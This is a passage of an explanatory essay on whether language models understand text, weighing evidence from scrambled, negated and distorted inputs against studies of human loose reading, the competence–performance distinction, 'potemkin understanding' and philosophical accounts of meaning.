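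Activations from different models can't be compared number by number, so for each model the researchers averaged the activations over the words of each sentence and measured the distance between every pair of sentences. They calculated the correlation between two models' rankings of these distances. The correlation is higher when the models agree on which sentences are closer together, such as when both place a sentence about a dog closer to one about a cat than to one about taxes.

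When both models received the same 750 intact sentences, the average correlation was 0.47. One model then received altered versions of the sentences.

| Sentences given to the second model | Correlation with the first model |
|---|---|
| intact | 0.47 |
| paraphrased | 0.44 |
| words scrambled | 0.22 |
| content words only, scrambled | 0.21 |

Scrambling cut the similarity by more than half even though it kept all the words, while paraphrasing changed many of them and hardly affected it. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the intact ones nearly as well as intact sentences did, and better than paraphrases. Through the middle layers, the scrambled sentences matched less and less, while the paraphrases came closer to the originals. The early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present, which fits the finding that BERT's early layers assign "onion" its usual role wherever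 it stands in the sentence.

Other changes of meaning had very uneven effects. Pairs such as "Nobody is riding the bicycle" and "A person is riding the bicycle" lowered the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely changed it. The models may still have represented the swap, because averaging over all the words can hide which noun was the subject. The probes on BERT did find that information in the activations of individual words.

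The large effect of negation is also compatible with the repeated answers to negated questions, because negation often moved the word scores in the right direction but not far enough to change the answer.

Scrambling might work the same way in classifiers that give the scrambled sentence the same label as the original. Word order could change the middle-layer activations, but the final layer, fine-tuned on a task that seldom requires word order, could still produce the same label with high confidence. Wu and Khosla didn't measure labels or confidence, so their results can't confirm this. A direct test would replace a classifier's middle-layer activations for a scrambled sentence with those for the intact one and check whether its confidence changes.

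## Does ignoring meaning show a lack of understanding?

When a model gives the same confident answer after a sentence has lost its meaning, it is tempting to conclude that the model never understood the sentence. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The edit removed or changed the meaning of the text.
2. A system that understood the original text would then have changed its answer or become less confident.
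3. The model did neither.
4. So the model did not understand the original text.

Pham and colleagues explicitly state the assumption in the second line. They expect an agent that truly understands language to reject a shuffled sentence, or to perform at chance if it cannot reject inputs.

Experimenters can measure whether a model keeps its answer and its confidence after an edit, but whether the edit removed the meaning depends on the text. Many scrambled sentences are still readable, but Welbl's team clearly changed the meaning of a question about Fort Caroline when they put Robert Oppenheimer's name in it. Even in such clear cases, the model's failure to react shows a lack of understanding only if a system that understood would have reacted, and if the response to the edited text reveals something about how the model handles the original.

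### Classifiers that cannot object

A system that understands a text may still have no way to show that it has noticed a problem. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives an example from image recognition, where some networks confidently classify meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the same pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, but the network has to pick one of its labels.

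Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, asking them to choose between the network's label for such patterns and one or more random alternatives, such as "bagel" or "starfish". People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. Firestone points out that someone can be confident that "crossword puzzle" is the best label available without believing that the picture shows a crossword puzzle.

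RoBERTa's 0.97 for a scrambled hypothesis might therefore mean only that "entailment" fits much better than "neutral" or "contradiction". But Zhou and Firestone's result shows only that people beat chance, not that they would be nearly certain. When Gupta's team asked people to label damaged sentence pairs, the labels were right about as often as guesses would be. Having to choose from a few labels also doesn't force a classifier to put 97% of its probability on one of them.

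The excuse is also weaker when a model can respond to nonsense with a low score. Pham and colleagues tested models that rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. They shuffled the words of one sentence in each pair and expected most ratings to drop to near zero. The ratings hardly changed, and their correlation with the dataset's own ratings fell only from 0.897 to 0.878. A lenient reader might also give a shuffled sentence a high rating for being about the same thing. Leniency doesn't explain the answer about Oppenheimer, though, because that model could have abstained, and chatbots aren't limited to a fixed set of answers.

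### How loosely people read

People also miss changes of meaning. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In the original 1981 experiments, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, despite having the relevant knowledge.

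People may answer a question that contains an error out of politeness, noticing the error but answering the question they think the experimenter meant. Or they may not care enough to read closely. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested both explanations in four experiments with 914 people. Each person answered 40 questions, half of which had been distorted to contain an error. The answer options always included one for unanswerable questions and another for "don't know". In two of the experiments, some participants won or lost up to 30 cents per answer.

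| Test | Distorted questions answered as if sound (%) |
|---|---|
| Open questions, 1981 | 52.3 |
| True-or-false statements beginning with the wrong name, 1981 | 26.5 |
| Multiple choice, students | 49 |
| Multiple choice, online participants | 53 |
| Multiple choice, no money at stake | 45 |
| Multiple choice, 30 cents at stake per answer | 39 |

The last two rows combine two experiments. Money reduced the errors slightly, mainly because people chose "don't know" more often; they did not give more correct answers. Lack of knowledge was not the main cause either. When Speckmann and Unkelbach counted only questions for which an online participant could later name the right person or thing, the error rate was still 52%.

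Some researchers favour an explanation called partial matching, in which people compare only some parts of a question with what they remember and answer if enough of it fits. Question-answering models similarly settle on a phrase that shares words with the question. Partial matching also shows that a reader can understand a text in general and still fail to react to a change in it, even when a suitable option is on the screen.

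The resemblance is limited, however. In the 1981 experiments, the illusion was stronger when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the right one, and it disappeared when the wrong name was Nixon. Robert Oppenheimer is at least as far in meaning from Fort Caroline as Nixon is from Noah, yet the BERT model answered with a confidence of 0.99. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Welbl's team had searched for replacements that would fool the model, and a fairer one would give people the same questions.

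### Good enough for the task

The Moses illusion is one of several findings behind the idea of "good enough" comprehension. In *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension*, Ferreira and Patson (2007) argue that people usually interpret language only in as much detail as their task requires. A listener mostly needs to give a suitable reply and seldom has to prove that they understood every word.

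Some of their evidence comes from sentences that mislead readers, such as "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib". The baby is playing, and the sentence doesn't state that Mary bathed it, but most people answer "yes" when asked whether she did. The question might suggest this reading, so researchers also had people just recall the sentence. Most still recalled that Mary had bathed the baby.

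People can misunderstand much simpler sentences too. In a 2003 experiment, Ferreira had students listen to sentences like "The dog was bitten by the man" and name who did the biting. According to *Is Passive Syntax Semantically Constrained?*, the students reversed the roles in about 25% of the implausible sentences. They had no trouble with "It was the man who bit the dog", so the passive form was part of the problem. Ferreira and Patson suggest that people assume the first noun names the one who acts.

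These human errors look much like BERT's errors on the HANS test, where it accepted that "the judge called the lawyer" implies "the lawyer called the judge". But people erred far less often, and their errors turned an odd statement into a sensible one. Knowledge of the world can't explain BERT's mistake, because judges and lawyers are equally likely to call each other.

Correcting odd sentences can be useful, because speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I left the briefcase in my cigar" almost certainly means that they left the cigar in the briefcase, and a listener who insisted on the literal meaning would understand less. Researchers describe this as reading through a noisy channel, where the listener allows for errors and works out what the speaker probably meant. A model that ignores the "not" in a strange question might be doing the same. This explanation works only if the corrected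 version is much more plausible than the literal one, which is true of the cigar sentence but not of one about a judge calling a lawyer.

Recordings of electrical brain activity show one response, the N400, that is normally stronger when a word fits its context badly, and another, the P600, that is associated with revising the structure of a sentence. In a study that Ferreira and Patson describe, sentences in which, for example, a fox shot a poacher produced a P600 in readers but no N400. The researchers concluded that readers had first arrived at the plausible meaning, in which the poacher shot the fox, and then noticed that it conflicted with the grammar.

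Even this sign of a conflict can be missing. *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* reports no P600 for subject-verb agreement errors, such as "the dogs barks", when they were outside the part of the sentence in focus. So the brain can respond to some errors that a person's answer doesn't reveal, and fail to show the usual response to others. A language model's activations and answers can also differ in whether they reflect an error.

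People sometimes accept sentences that have no coherent meaning. In one experiment described by Ferreira and Patson, people judged sentences like "While Katie fixed the car hit a fire hydrant" grammatical about a third of the time. "More people have been to Russia than I have" also sounds fine to most people, though it starts by comparing numbers of people and ends as if it had compared numbers of visits. According to *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse*, people who accept such a sentence are often surprised at how hard it is to explain.

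These are perhaps the closest human equivalents of a confident answer to nonsense, but each is carefully built from stretches that are fine on their own, such as "Katie fixed the car". Sentences with their words in alphabetical order have few such stretches, and people in Gupta's study called nearly all of these sentences meaningless. Studies of human reading mostly record people's answers and not how sure they were, so they can't show whether people are as overconfident as the classifiers.

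### Similar errors in everyday reasoning

Current LLMs and people also make some of the same mistakes on intact text. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 LLMs short descriptions of everyday events with two possible completions. In one, soup is on the stove, someone turns the stove on, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models both did well on this, but when one word was changed so that the soup was on the table, both often failed to choose "colder".

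People chose correctly 71% of the time. A second group of 70 people often repeated their errors when they saw the same item again, and some justified them, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Gemma 4 12B's answers matched people's best, and the kinds of problem that were hard for people were mostly hard for it too (a correlation of 0.89). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 chose correctly more often than people did (90% and 87%), but their answers were less like people's.

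Studdiford and Lupyan also found neurons in the models that responded to specific content, such as whether an object was a painting or a city, and others that responded to the abstract structure of the problem. Interfering with the content-specific neurons reduced the match with human answers more than interfering with the abstract ones. They conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and LLMs relies heavily on pattern matching.

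The intervention supports that conclusion for the models, but the evidence about people is indirect, since two systems can make the same errors for different reasons. It still weakens the common inference that a system sensitive to irrelevant details cannot reason, because by that standard most people could not reason either.

People who understand a text can still miss changes in its meaning when they read loosely, so failing to react to a change doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding. It may still be true that a reader who understands a text would usually notice a large change. The dropped premise, the question "did" and the alphabetical sentences are large changes, so comparison with human readers does little to excuse a model's high confidence after them.

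### Competence and performance

Even if a reader who understood the text would have noticed the change, a model that missed it may still be able to understand. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. For example, a fluent speaker who knows the grammar can still lose track of a long sentence because of limited memory.

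Firestone argues that researchers should apply the distinction to machines, as they already do to infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

The distinction can also help show that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, this failure was much better evidence that he lacked the competence for language.

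Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for LLMs without referring to knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it:

- **Extra demands of the task.** A model may have to do something besides what the test is meant to measure. When asked which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, some models answer worse than their own probabilities for the two sentences would suggest. They have to compare sentences and follow an answer format as well as track the grammar.
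- **Too little computation.** One experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about glow sticks in jars: "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It first preferred "jars". Given more internal processing steps, it switched to "glow sticks".
- **Interference.** A network may have learned a general method while another process disrupts the result. Small networks trained on a type of addition, for instance, can contain a correct general procedure and still make errors because they have also memorised examples.

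Some failures with negation look like interference, since Zhou and colleagues traced them to attention heads that promote the usual answer despite the "not". Answers to flawed questions are harder to explain by a lack of computation, because reasoning models in AbstentionBench abstained less often than the ordinary models they were built from.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities an LLM gives to pieces of text as its competence, and its replies to prompts as its performance. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format may still give the right continuation a higher probability. By this standard, the pretrained models that Feldman's team tested are competent with word order, even if classifiers fine-tuned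 from similar models largely ignore it.

### When a shortcut is available

A model that uses a shortcut may be able to do the task properly when it has to. In a well-known case from vision that Firestone describes, many image networks classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, whereas people see a cat. Researchers then trained networks on pictures in which texture did not indicate the category, and these networks classified the cat by its shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could use shape all along but didn't need to until their training required it.

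That conclusion uses "competence" too broadly. The new training changed the network, so it shows that such networks can learn to use shape, not that they already could. Firestone's own example of a real lack of knowledge is an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin. That person could learn Mandarin too, but that wouldn't mean they had understood it all along.

Some classifiers learned to label shuffled sentences "invalid" after extra training. This shows that the task is learnable, and perhaps that the pretrained model already had some of the necessary information, but not that the original classifier understood the sentences. Improvement after a change to the prompt is better evidence of understanding, because the model itself stays the same. When Slobodkin's team told models what to do if a passage didn't contain the answer to a question, the models became much better at recognising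 such questions.

Tests can also show how a model performs without the usual shortcuts. LLMs did well on the cue-free pairs from 2026, while BERT classifiers mostly failed on HANS examples where word overlap was misleading, even though pretrained BERT can tell subjects from objects. The answer to whether "the model" understands may therefore differ between a pretrained model and a classifier made from it.

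Defenders of a model can misuse the distinction by blaming any failure on an unnamed obstacle. Firestone's approach suggests naming the obstacle, removing it and repeating the test. The BERT model that answered the question about Oppenheimer already had the option to abstain, so the claim that it could have noticed the problem needs other evidence.

### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Inferring understanding from correct answers is no safer. Millière and Rathkopf compare a model that succeeds for the wrong reasons to a student who cheats on an exam. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes the case more formally, starting with why exams can test people's understanding.

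A few exam questions can test whether someone understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and also write haikus incorrectly, so one good question reveals the mistake.

In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant text x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. They call a set of questions S a keystone if it is a smallest set that satisfies the following condition for every interpretation f that a person might have:

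if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore have understood the concept. The same isn't guaranteed for an LLM that can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would. If the model answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation f differs from the correct one, f*, Mancoridis and colleagues call the result potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

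Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28 |
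| Produce an example under given conditions | 0.40 | 40 |
| Edit a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40 |

The rate for the first task is twice the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. In one published case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

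In another test, models wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether what they had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, so such contradictions are not inevitable in LLMs. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the rates may be quite different for models from late 2026.

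The theory assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that such a person would not make, but their main results include no human error rate for comparison. The assumption isn't always true, since Studdiford and Lupyan cite earlier research in which people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for odd. Some of the models' errors could also come from the kind of obstacles Millière and Rathkopf describe. For example, finding a word that rhymes takes more than knowing what a rhyme scheme is.

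The framework still helps identify the assumptions behind any test of understanding, whether the result is a failure or a success. If a person were 97% sure that an alphabetical list of words followed from a premise, we could conclude that they probably didn't understand the task, but only because we know how people fail. If models can succeed without understanding in ways that people can't, they might also understand and still fail in ways that people don't.

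### What understanding might require

Philosophers and linguists disagree widely about what understanding is, and on some of their accounts, the results of experiments with damaged text are almost irrelevant to whether a language model understands.

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) summarises one account, from Bender and Koller (2020), in which meaning is a relation between expressions and the intentions behind them. On this account, a model trained only on text doesn't understand language, because it has no perceptual contact with the things speakers talk about and so can't learn what they intend to communicate. An imaginary person who had read every book but had never seen, heard or touched anything would be in a similar position.

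Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reach an even stronger conclusion from the role of intentions. Their argument starts with ambiguous sentences such as "A bat is stuck in the window", which can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and says this sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false, even if everyone else in the room thinks of the cricket bat. What she said therefore depends on what she intended.

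They extend this to all words. A string of letters has no meaning by itself, and a community could have used it to mean almost anything. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, and the speaker's intention helps determine which convention applies. If LLMs have no such intentions, their outputs have no literal meaning, however useful they are to readers.

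Both steps are open to challenge. An intention may be needed to choose between two meanings of "bat" but not for a word that has an established meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the established meaning also rests on conventions and intentions, but those intentions could be the community's rather than those of whoever produces the sentence. Lederman and Mahowald describe a related view that people can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. The dispute is then about whether an LLM belongs to that community.

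On either of these intention-based accounts, a model could reject every shuffled sentence and object to every false premise, yet still not understand anything. Its behaviour would at most be indirect evidence about whether it has intentions or contact with the world. A person who misses the error in the Moses question has both and still understands English.

Behavioural tests carry much more weight if meaning depends on conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), as summarised by Lederman and Mahowald, propose that a word's meaning consists in how its concept relates to other concepts. "Dog", for example, gets its meaning partly from its connections with "animal", "bark" and "pet". On this account, a system that captures enough of these relations can use words meaningfully even if it has never perceived what they refer to.

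Natural language inference tests such relations directly. If a model treats "A robin is not a" like "A robin is a", its use of "not" lacks part of the word's role in English. On this account, the failures on negation and HANS are evidence against understanding, and correct answers to pairs without known cues are evidence for it. Understanding would often be a matter of degree, since a model can draw the right inferences from "animal" and the wrong ones from "not". Nonsense is less informative, because a scrambled sentence has no established role for the model to get wrong. Labelling one with high confidence is a fault, but not necessarily a mistake about what the words mean. Zimmerman and colleagues are similarly cautious about correct answers, and don't treat their results with invented languages as evidence that models understand as people do.

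Lederman and Mahowald examine a third possibility, which they call bibliotechnism. On this view, an LLM is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library, and the text it produces inherits its meaning from theirs. A photocopy of a Shakespeare biography refers to him because the original does, even if someone made the copy by accident, and the copier needs no beliefs or intentions.

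LLMs also write sentences that nobody has written before, and it is less obvious how these could inherit a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces the names in a sentence with random others. It might turn a sentence about Shakespeare's birth into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the words come from meaningful text and the program keeps the original sentence's structure. A program that picked single words at random could produce a grammatical sentence only by luck. Lederman and Mahowald judge that such a sentence would have no meaning as a whole, although each of its words would.

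The difference is that the first program's output depends on the structure of its input. As a rough test, they ask whether a system would reliably produce text with a certain feature if its input had that feature, and without it otherwise. Experiments with shuffled and negated sentences test for a similar dependence, although they mostly measure labels and short answers. They can show which features of a text affect a model's output. Under bibliotechnism, however, passing the test would show only that the output can inherit meaning, not that the system understands it, just as a library doesn't understand its books.

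Lederman and Mahowald think this view has trouble with new names. An LLM can invent a name for something it has just made up and then apparently use the name to refer to that thing. The name can't have inherited this reference from the training data, because nobody used it that way there. They argue that supposing the model has beliefs, desires and intentions of a limited kind would explain such cases more simply.

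For this they rely on interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. They argue that anyone who gives the theory some credence should treat new names as some evidence that LLMs have these states. The theory is controversial, and it would also make the failures with damaged text count as evidence. A belief about what the Spanish did with Fort Caroline would explain why a model answers "San Mateo" to the original question, but not why it gives the same answer, with slightly more confidence, when the question is about Robert Oppenheimer.
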